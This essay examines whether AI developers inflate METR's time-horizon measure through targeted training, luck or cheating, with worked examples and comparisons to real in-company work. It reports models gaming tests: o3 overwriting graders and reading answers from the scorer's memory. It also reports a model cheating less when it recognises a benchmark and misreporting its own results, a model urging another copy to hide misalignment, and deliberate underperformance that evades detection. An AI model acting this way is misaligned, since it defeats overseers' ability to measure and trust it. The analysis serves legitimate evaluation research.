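One of METR's RE-Bench tasks is almost the same as an exercise that Anthropic describes as a test of its models. Anthropic does not say that it trains on such problems, but a company that checks every model for a skill presumably wants the skill to improve. This may help explain why Opus 4.6 did so well on the public RE-Bench tasks. It could have done so without seeing those tasks if Anthropic had made it good at speeding up programs for other reasons.

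Outsiders can't check what share of training such exercises make up, and no leading developer appears to publish a list of its training exercises. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research to avoid helping competitors, and the same reasoning would apply to a list like that.

### Does the resemblance show intent?

METR's suite would resemble developers' training even if no developer had looked at the chart, because METR chose its subjects partly to match what developers were already working on. Developers also have strong commercial reasons, apart from METR, to train for long programming tasks. Programmers pay for tools that do more of their work, and developers use the same tools in their own work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A model that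 can handle longer programming jobs brings in customers and speeds up the development of the next model.

The timing of the speedup is better evidence than developers' motives. Ben West's first estimate was that horizons were already doubling about every four months in 2024, before METR had published anything a developer could aim at. The Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024, about a year before METR's chart appeared.

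If developers had started to aim at the chart after March 2025, and had succeeded, growth should have sped up around then. METR's November 2026 estimate was one doubling every 3.6 months, close to West's estimate of four. The comparison is crude because West had only a few models. Also, ryan_greenblatt's August 2025 estimates did show faster growth in 2025 than in 2024. Noise could hide a moderate effect, but a large one is unlikely.

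The Epoch index counts against the idea that developers have tuned their models to METR's suite in particular. It is less helpful for judging whether they favour verifiable tasks in general, because its acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and heavy training on such tasks would raise both the index and METR's horizons.

Some results look odd if developers were aiming at METR's number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but on none between two and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* notes that TH1 had only six tasks in that longer range, mostly cybersecurity contests, and suggests that Anthropic had avoided training on hacking because the skill is dangerous. A company trying to raise its horizon would have trained its model on tasks like those. But the paper's explanation is a guess, and a model can fail six tasks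 for many reasons.

Claude Opus 4.5's large jump in December 2025 also did not come mainly from the range that the post had identified as easy to prepare for. A reader who replied to the post compared the models' success rates by task length and estimated that Opus 4.5 was about three months ahead of the trend on tasks of 8 to 16 hours, but only about one month ahead on those of two to four hours. The estimate doesn't rule out special preparation, because the longest tasks include RE-Bench problems, some of which are public.

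Better evidence of intent would come from cases where customers and METR's scoring reward different behaviour. A programmer commenting in the online forum thread *tdko's shortform* described one. He sometimes misunderstood his own program and gave an AI an impossible job. GPT-5 would work for a long time and change his code until the result looked vaguely like success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stopped and asked what he wanted.

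He preferred the second behaviour but thought it probably scored worse on METR's test, where an agent has nobody to ask. If a developer's new models became more stubborn in this way against its customers' wishes, that would suggest the developer cared more about scores than usefulness. One person's impression of two models is far too little evidence to show such a pattern.

### Longer tasks as a goal

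It is much clearer that developers want models to do longer tasks. Anthropic's essay divides the company's work into stages. In the current stage, agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last, which the essay calls "closing the loop", agents would build and train new models. Agents that could do this would almost necessarily have long time horizons, since building a model takes skilled people months of connected work.

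Closing the loop is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, according to Mowshowitz (2026). His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* summarises the document that the company submitted to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. None of his ten main takeaways concerns METR's chart. The filing is strong evidence that Anthropic wants AI to do long research tasks, but nothing in his summary suggests that it is pursuing a particular METR score.

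Anthropic does use METR's numbers in public. The time horizon is the first evidence from outside the company in its essay, which quotes the figures for three Claude models. Anthropic adds that if the trend holds, in 2026 AI could complete tasks that take people days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks.

Anthropic presents these as forecasts. It uses a different measure to track progress inside the company. It sorts people's requests to Claude Code into four levels, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems, and has another copy of Claude judge whether each session succeeded. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The levels reflect how much a person has left for the agent to work out, not how long the job takes.

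Other developers have also started to measure task length in their own work, as the OpenAI and Google data that Naam cites show. Their managers can therefore track task length and try to increase it, whether or not they care about METR's measure.

Anthropic has described time horizons in ways that make them easy to misread. It introduces the trend as the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete on their own", but the figures it gives are 50% horizons, the task lengths at which models are expected to succeed only half the time. Later it writes that METR found Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but that is how long the tasks would take a person.

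Announcements that an agent "ran for 30 hours" have the opposite problem, because they give the agent's running time and not the human time. Anthropic's essay contains examples that show how far the two can diverge:

- In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found and confirmed a fix in about two hours, and Anthropic thought the work would normally have taken two to three days.
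- In another, a group of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for 800 cumulative hours. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the same problem and made much less progress. Many agents shared the 800 hours, and the essay gives no figure for how long a person would have needed to match their result.
- In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is a lot of labour, but many people could have shared it, so under METR's definition it is much closer to hundreds of short tasks than to one task of four years.

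A company can make an agent run longer by making it slower, giving it more jobs or running several copies, without improving its time horizon. Claims about running time therefore show that developers want to advertise long, unattended work, but they are poor evidence that developers are aiming at METR's measure.

### Rewards for a high score and for a low one

A high horizon is good publicity for a developer. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that on some days the whole technology world seemed to be waiting for the next update to METR's graph. Witkin, who thinks the graph deserves much less attention, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". METR runs the test itself, so a developer whose model tops the chart gets publicity that looks independent.

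*How to game the METR plot* suggests that the chart may also have influenced large investment decisions, but its evidence is anecdotal, and its writer admits to never having been in the relevant boardrooms.

A low horizon can help a developer show that a model is safe, as it did for OpenAI in METR's November 2025 assessment. A finding that the model has crossed a danger threshold could force the developer to pay for stricter safeguards or delay a release, so a developer facing that kind of assessment has a reason to want a low horizon.

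OpenAI has used the benchmark SWE-bench Verified both to promote its models and to track their risks. Scores on it were standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI also said that tracking and forecasting the kind of abilities it measures was an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. A higher score could therefore help sell a model while also raising concerns about its safety.

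Anthropic's securities filing shows a similar tension, at least as Mowshowitz describes it. The company tells investors that its future depends on AI that can improve AI, but Mowshowitz thinks it also plays down the dangers considerably, mentioning existential risk only briefly because it wants to look as much like a normal company as possible. A very long time horizon would support the business plan but make the company's reassurance about the dangers less convincing.

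A company may also publicise a high number to warn people rather than to boast. Anthropic argues in its essay that AI capable of building its successors could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for, and cites METR's trend as support. Customers still learn from such a warning that the product is very capable.

A developer that wants a low score from METR will find it hard to get one, because METR runs the test, picks the scaffold, and tries to find a set-up in which the model does well. METR publishes the horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it trusts. So a developer can't easily have METR report a modest horizon to people assessing risk and an impressive one to everybody else.

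The result could still be misleadingly low if a developer gave METR a version of the model trained to do badly on certain tasks, or if the model deliberately underperformed. Cheating can make the result too high, when a model exploits the scoring program and gets credit for work it has not done.

METR looked for problems of both kinds when it tested GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI monitor read the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The monitor also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. The monitoring is only as good as the model's written reasoning, and the checklist depends on the developer answering honestly. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would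 take considerable further work.

At the moment, developers probably have a stronger incentive to score high than to score low. Every update to the chart brings publicity, while no company framework or law appears to use a time horizon as a threshold. If a regulator adopted one, say by requiring extra safeguards above a horizon of 100 hours, developers would have a direct financial reason to keep their models' measured horizons just below it.

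## How would aiming at the number change what it measures?

If developers aimed at METR's time horizon, it could rise without models getting any better at long tasks, depending on how developers raised it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when people optimize for it, which it calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each would distort the time horizon differently.

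### Four ways the measure could fail

Every measured horizon depends partly on ability and partly on luck, so the highest of several measurements tends to be a lucky one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this regressional effect with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The tallest player is seldom the best, though tall players tend to be better. Suppose a developer has five versions of a model, all with a true horizon of 10 hours, and luck typically moves each measurement by about 19%, or a quarter of a doubling. The highest of the five measurements would then be a little over 12 hours on average.

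Luck can inflate the trend even if nobody aims at the number. METR fits its trend line to models that were among the best of their time, and some of them probably ranked that high partly by luck. If luck raised every score by the same percentage, the slope wouldn't change. But measurement errors have grown as the best models have become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, so luck probably raises recent records by a larger percentage than early ones. Weighing a surprising score against other evidence can correct for luck, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls this effect the easiest of the four kinds of Goodhart's law to beat.

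The extremal effect occurs when optimization pushes things outside the range where the measure and the goal go together. Nguyen and Fithian found one range where human time and AI success go together, between 2 and 30 minutes, and they had almost no data beyond a day. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some tasks would take people an extremely long time and AIs very little. Training might produce its largest gains on such tasks, which take people a long time because they are tedious, not because they are hard. METR's rule that a long task must not split into independent pieces excludes the most obvious cases, such as a thousand separate sums, but it still allows a single tedious job, such as tracing one fault through a very long log.

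The causal effect occurs when two things go together only because something else produces both. In the example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case of training on a surface feature. OpenAI trained a model with an automatic judge that happened to give higher scores to text mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, OpenAI used its outputs to train new models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

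METR's tasks also have surface features, such as complete instructions and scoring by a program. A model that is good at long software jobs will usually handle these conditions well, but a developer can also train a model specifically for them. The model might learn to guess what hidden tests check, or when to stop and submit. Its score would then rise without any improvement at work that has no tests. METR found a gap of this kind in 2025, when it ran an agent on a few real tasks from its experiment with experienced programmers. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Such a gap can exist without anyone aiming at METR's chart, but aiming at it would probably widen the gap.

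By gaming, people usually mean the adversarial effect, in which someone actively manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not study this effect because the models in its experiments weren't powerful enough to manipulate the measure, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were. By 2025, METR was regularly catching models doing this.

### How far a few tasks can move the curve

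A simplified example shows how much a developer could gain by training on a few tasks, such as the 14 that *How to game the METR plot* identified as decisive in 2025.

Suppose a suite has equal numbers of tasks at 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours, and a model succeeds on 73%, 50%, 27% and 12% of them. METR's curve fits these results almost perfectly, with a slope *β* of about 0.72, and gives a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. The 80% horizon is 60 × (1/4)^(1/0.72), or about 9 minutes.

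Now the developer trains the model on half of the 4-hour tasks. The model's success rate rises to 93% on those tasks and stays at 27% on the other half, so its average for the group is 60%. Nothing else changes. Refitting the curve with METR's method lowers *β* to about 0.55 and raises the 50% horizon to about 108 minutes. The 80% horizon, 108 × (1/4)^(1/0.55), is still about 9 minutes.

| | Before | After training on half of the 4-hour tasks | New fitted curve | Real gain with the same 50% horizon |
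|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 15 minutes | 73% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Success at 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Success at 4 hours | 27% | 60% | 39% | 36% |
| Success at 16 hours | 12% | 12% | 23% | 17% |
| 50% horizon | 60 min | 108 min | | 108 min |
| 80% horizon | 9 min | 9 min | | 16 min |

The model has practised an eighth of the suite and improved at nothing else, yet its horizon is 1.8 times as long. At the growth rate METR estimated in November 2026, that is about three months of progress. The last column shows a model that reached 108 minutes by improving across the whole suite, with the slope unchanged. Both models average about 49% success over the whole suite, which is why their 50% horizons are the same. Their 80% horizons differ, and so do their success rates in the separate groups. The trained model scores 60% at four hours, where the curve predicts 39%, and 12% at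 16 hours, where the curve predicts 23%.

Real suites are just as sensitive. One reader who replied to the post compared models' average success rates with their horizons. OpenAI's o3 scored about 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The five-point gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 is eight or nine tasks out of 170, if all tasks count equally.

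The post also suggested that METR's choice of curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically, since average success rates and a fixed slope were enough to reproduce it. A METR researcher replied that many other curves give the same trend, and tested one as an example. The researcher thought the trend was exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of human time and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. The post's writer largely accepted this, but still considered the match between the subjects of METR's tasks and the developers' priorities the more serious problem. That seems right, because a different curve would apply to all the models alike, while training on similar tasks helps only the models that had it.

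For the same reason, the usual defence of the slope, that errors shift every model's horizon equally, is weaker here. GPT-4 did not benefit from exercises that developers built in 2025. Suppose horizons really double every seven months, and over one year developers also inflate the measured horizons by a factor of 1.8, as in the example. Measured horizons would then double about 2.6 times that year instead of 1.7, and the doubling time would appear to be 4.7 months. To keep up that pace, developers would have to add another factor of 1.8 each year, and after three years the measured horizons would be almost six times too long. A one-time effort to raise the score therefore produces a burst of growth that fades, and forecasts made during the burst give dates that are too early.

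### Cheating on METR's tests

METR began to see frequent reward hacking in early 2025, and the cheating was obvious. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring software's memory, found the correct answer already computed there, and returned it. The program also switched off a step needed for accurate timing, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the function that graded its work with one that always reported success.

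METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench's machine learning problems, or at least 30%, and on one of them the model cheated in every run. METR suggested this was because the model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though those tasks are also harder and use different scaffolding. RE-Bench supplies only a few of the tasks used to measure time horizons, but each counts as eight hours long, and the longest tasks have the most influence on a strong model's horizon.

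The models were not simply misunderstanding the task. METR showed o3 its own plan from the graphics task and asked whether it followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. In a test with 20 attempts per prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of attempts with the original instructions and in 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. With so few attempts, the difference is probably chance, but the request clearly brought no improvement. METR knew of only one similar case among its human baselines, even though the contractors earned more for better scores. However, they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR saw occasionally.

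METR doesn't use its tests to train the models, so the models aren't rewarded for cheating on them. METR attributes the cheating to reinforcement learning on exercises that probably resemble its tests more than they resemble ordinary conversations with users. Heavier training on automatically scored tasks could therefore raise the horizon both by making models more skilled and by making them better at fooling scoring programs.

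METR's standard rule is to count a run with cheating as a failure. For three OpenAI models, there are also figures that show what the horizon would have been otherwise:

| Model | Cheating counted as failure | Cheating runs discarded | Cheating counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2.7 hours | not given | 3.8 hours |
| GPT-5.4 (spring 2026) | 5.7 hours | not given | about 13 hours |
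| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 hours | 71 hours | more than 270 hours |

The rule for scoring cheating can decide which company appears to be ahead. According to gentic.news, METR's standard scoring put GPT-5.4 well behind Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If cheating had counted as success, GPT-5.4 would have been slightly ahead.

No column in the table gives the correct time horizon. Counting cheating as failure makes the horizon too short if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs removes evidence where METR needs it most. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left no data on several informative long tasks, and the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Even under the standard rule, the interval was 5 to 40 hours. METR (2026) reported that the model had the highest detected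 cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its usual scaffold, and said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. Saturation explains part of the widening gap between the columns.

METR still had to judge how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. Based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models. This is a sensible way to treat a noisy result, and *Embedded Agency* recommends much the same remedy for luck. But an estimate based partly on the trend can't be an independent test of the trend. If cheating makes more measurements unusable, METR's chart will contain less evidence about whether growth is continuing.

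By December 2026, some developers had apparently reduced cheating by their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests by the security company Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

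A model that rarely cheats on a test may cheat more often in ordinary use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also hard to spot, because its reports misstated the numbers in its own code, and at first the grader seemed to be wrong.

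If this holds up more widely, METR might measure such a model quite accurately, because the model would mostly do the tasks honestly when it recognised a test. The horizon would then overstate what users get. METR warned in 2025 that developers who penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also reward cheating that the monitor misses. It suggested that developers fix the flaw in the scoring program without punishing the model, which is safer but takes more work. METR also said it would need to check more carefully if blatant cheating disappeared.

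### Doing worse on purpose

Strategic underperformance would make the horizon too short. In the worked example, suppose the model deliberately fails half of the 4-hour and 16-hour tasks it could have done, so that its success rates there are 13.5% and 6%. Its 50% horizon falls by only a fifth, from 60 to about 48 minutes, and its 80% horizon rises from 9 to 11 minutes because the curve becomes steeper. A model could therefore hide half of its successes on the longest tasks, which matter most for judging danger, and nobody would notice the change in the published number because the measurement has an error of a factor of two.

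METR therefore has to look for underperformance in other ways. For GPT-5, an AI monitor read the model's reasoning. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed its key assumptions and asked OpenAI to confirm them. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and that no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR also usually treats benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what a model can do in practice, which is sound if the model is trying its best. If the model were holding back, the results would be a lower limit and would not support METR's safety argument.

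The model's written reasoning may also become weaker evidence. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had found and reported it. OpenAI avoids training on the model's written reasoning, to reduce the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. But the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw the model reason a good deal about the test environment. METR said it might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

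### METR's defences and what they cost

Keeping most of the tasks private protects them but makes METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can reanalyse the passes and failures that METR publishes, as several have, but they can't look at most of the long tasks to judge whether they are hard or only tedious. For open-source models, METR also has to find a provider that runs the model correctly and agrees not to retain any data.

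Choosing a scaffold on separate practice tasks keeps METR from overestimating a model. If its staff tried ten scaffolds on the real test and kept the best result, they would be selecting for luck, just like the developer with five versions of a model. But a scaffold that works well on a few practice tasks may not suit the longest tasks in the test, and then the model looks weaker than it is.

Checking for cheating takes more labour. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, METR's staff also look for them by hand, and several people review each flagged run before METR changes its score. Even so, some cheating may go undetected. METR compared two early detection methods, a search for unusually high scores and an AI monitor, on the same RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two cases of cheating, the monitor found two more, and the search for high scores found one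 more. There may be other cases that both methods missed, and METR said its counts might be significant underestimates.

The review also depends on reviewers understanding what they read. Telling a clever optimization from cheating can take close knowledge of the task, and METR expects that it may eventually lose confidence in its manual reviews. Cheating that passes review counts as success. As tasks get longer, each run will have more code to read, and fewer people will be able to read it well.

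Outside testing removes the developer's own choices from the measurement, but METR depends on the developer for access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a version without the usual safety restrictions, neither of which ordinary customers get. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, and understood the review to be a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic's redactions in METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research show that this kind of right can affect what is published.

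These defences work best against direct cheating and the use of METR's own tasks. They do little against heavy training on similar tasks, because that training breaks no rule. METR can respond only by adding different kinds of tasks, and every change to the suite makes new horizons harder to compare with old ones.

### When the number stays correct

A developer can raise the horizon by making its model more capable. If it trains the model on a wide variety of long tasks, and the model gets better at planning, finding its own mistakes and recovering from them, then the model will also succeed more often on long tasks it has never practised. The developer's motive matters less than whether the gains extend beyond the training tasks, so the horizon would still be accurate even if the developer did this purely for publicity.

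Some gains do reach users. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Developers have plainly worked on this skill, and METR's RE-Bench tasks reward it, but it is also useful to anyone who needs a faster program. However, METR tested only one task, which a program can score easily, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the same gains extend to work where success is harder to measure.

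Training on tasks like METR's can leave the time horizon correct for some kinds of work and too high for others. A horizon of 50 hours might be quite accurate for optimizing programs but far too long for designing a study. The Goodhart problem arises when people use the number to forecast AI ability in general, as most readers of the chart want to do.

### Telling inflation from real gains

In the worked example, targeted practice raised the 50% horizon but not the 80% horizon, which suggests comparing the two. When GPT-5 came out, its 50% horizon was about one and a half times o3's. Its 80% horizon was only a quarter longer, at 25 minutes against 20, according to METR figures quoted by tdko. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for the models in METR's original paper.

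The model's occasional failures on very short tasks are another explanation for this suspicious-looking gap. When METR (2026) counted those runs as successes, the ratio fell back to about four. A widening gap proves little by itself, but it is a reason to look at the separate task lengths.

The clearest warning so far is the 40% drop in Opus 4.6's time horizon when only private tasks are counted. METR's rough correction for errors in the human times lowered the private-task figure further, to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published 12 hours. But the drop came mostly from RE-Bench problems, and the pilot with Fable 5 suggests that ability at this kind of problem can be real. Many other recent models also had somewhat shorter 80% horizons without the public tasks.

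Changing the task suite offers a similar test, because a model that had practised for the old tasks should do worse on new ones. When METR moved to TH1.1, the horizons of the newer models rose and those of the oldest fell, which is the opposite of what narrow practice would produce. The test was weak, though, because all the added tasks came from HCAST, whose task descriptions had been public for some time.

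Comparisons with judgment tasks and real work are the most useful for forecasting, because they show how far gains extend beyond the kind of task that developers can easily train on. They are also the hardest to make, because people have to do the scoring. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested six models on real tasks from the organization's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. A single test like this can't show inflation, because a model may be improving on both automatically checked tasks and real work while still falling short on real work. Showing inflation requires a difference in growth, with scores on automatically checked tasks continuing to rise while results on judgment tasks and real work stay flat.

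| Comparison | If the number is inflated | If the gains are real | What else could cause the first pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% against 80% horizon | The 50% horizon rises and the 80% horizon hardly moves | Both rise by about the same factor | Failures on very short tasks flatten the curve |
| Old against new suite | The newest models lose the most on new tasks | The newest models keep their lead | The new tasks are harder at the lengths that matter for the newest models |
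| Public against private tasks | The gains come mostly from public tasks | The gains are similar on both | A few public tasks suit one model's real strengths |
| Verifiable against judgment tasks | Only the scores on verifiable tasks rise | Both rise, even if judgment tasks lag behind | Noisy human scoring hides gains in judgment |
| Tests against real use | Horizons grow, but people with the newer model get no more done | People finish real work sooner or do it better | Checking the AI's work takes up the time saved |

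## Do the newest results show the number moving away from real work?

METR's time horizons are now far longer than the tasks that agents can finish on their own inside the companies that build them. On METR's November 2026 trend line, the best models have a 50% horizon of roughly 45 hours. In the same month, OpenAI reported that its agents, working without help, complete fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them. The gap could exist because the horizons are inflated or because real work is messy. Whether the gap is growing matters more, and the data on that conflict.

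### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

TH2, the task suite that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November, goes well beyond the 30-hour limit of the earlier suites. Few of its tasks have formal human baselines, and METR estimated how long most of them would take people. Cost is an obvious obstacle to timing people on such long tasks. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its first contractors, one attempt at a 100-hour task would cost $5,000 to $10,000. About half of the contractors' attempts at the longer TH1 tasks failed, so getting three successful attempts at a single 100-hour task might take six attempts and cost $30,000 to $60,000.

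The newest models' horizons therefore depend heavily on estimates of how long tasks take people. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, these horizons could also be about double what they should be, a difference of 3.6 months of apparent progress at the November growth rate.

Kinniment and colleagues also compared tasks that take people equally long but differ in cost. Agents did somewhat worse on the costlier ones, so human time doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard for an AI. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, which gives developers a reason to prefer cheap exercises. If that preference were driving the trend, horizons should have grown faster on the cheaper tasks, but the doubling times were similar.

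METR tested judgment separately, with tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents were improving on tasks that are hard to verify, but their judgment was still worse than experts' where feedback is slow or unclear.

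Newsroom America reports that METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar by being competent enough to discuss, even if it isn't worth running.

Ratings like "clearly below" and "borderline above" show improvement but not how fast it is, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them to compare with the one on verifiable tasks. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

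### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on how well agents do in a company's own research. On tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

Results differ greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on a model's training but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If training on verifiable tasks fully explained where agents succeed, they should do well at code and badly at monitoring experiments. The tasks may have differed in length, but the pattern suggests that real work can be easy to verify and still hard for an agent.

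OpenAI described its method in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). For each task in researchers' sessions with coding agents, an AI classifier estimated how long a person would have needed and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July across several ranges of task length, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

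OpenAI said in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction explains how agents that fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks when left alone can meet this definition. Someone who can correct an agent partway through a task gets much more out of it than METR's tests would show, because the agents in those tests get no human help.

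The figures have several biases. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes many tasks that call for judgment, which would inflate the success rate. But researchers sometimes step in when the agent would have succeeded alone, so the unassisted success rate may be too low.

The largest problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose that in March agents succeed at half of routine three-hour tasks and a tenth of hard ones, and researchers delegate only the routine tasks. The success rate in the company's data is then 50%. By October the agents succeed at 80% of the routine tasks and 40% of the hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of both, so the measured rate is 60%. The agents improved by 30 percentage points on each kind of task, but the measured rate rose by only 10.

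The bias can also go the other way. If researchers start by delegating both kinds of task equally, the March rate is 30%. Once they learn to delegate only routine tasks, it rises to 50% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI says its researchers have instead been handing over more high-level and longer tasks over time, so the true improvement may be larger than the rise from 23% to 46% implies. METR's suite doesn't have this problem, since every model gets the same tasks.

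### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model's abilities and limits, includes similar data on Google staff's use of AI. Naam compared the two companies' figures with time horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project.

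All his comparisons use an 80% success rate. The table shows how many times longer each estimate is than the horizon inside the company.

| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the ECI, for matching models | 33 times | 41 times |
| Inferred from the ECI, for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |
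| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

The second row corresponds to an inferred horizon of 26.7 hours, so the 80% horizon inside the companies is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If Naam used the same internal figures in the first row, the matching models' inferred horizons would be a little over six hours.

Naam thinks the main reason is that benchmark designers prefer tasks a program can score, which are more clear-cut than real work, even in computer science. He credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to fix it. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

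Naam lists three objections to his argument. The first, that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, is a serious problem for the larger ratios. METR's November trend line, extended back to 1 September, gives a 50% horizon of about 27 hours, almost exactly his figure for the 80% horizon. METR's 80% horizons have been between four and ten times shorter than its 50% horizons, so its own trend implies an 80% horizon of roughly three to seven hours, or about 13 to 34 times OpenAI's internal figure. The 33-fold gap is at the top of this plausible range, while the 133-fold gap comes largely from the conversion.

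Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls its redaction of METR's assessment irresponsible. That assessment can't settle the question either. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-defined tasks, and that it falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when METR includes other companies' models. It is unclear how well the estimate carries over to more complex work. But to close a 33-fold gap, Anthropic would have to be five doublings ahead, which is a year and a half at the November growth rate. That long a lead is unlikely, because its best public model and OpenAI's are together at the top of Epoch AI's index.

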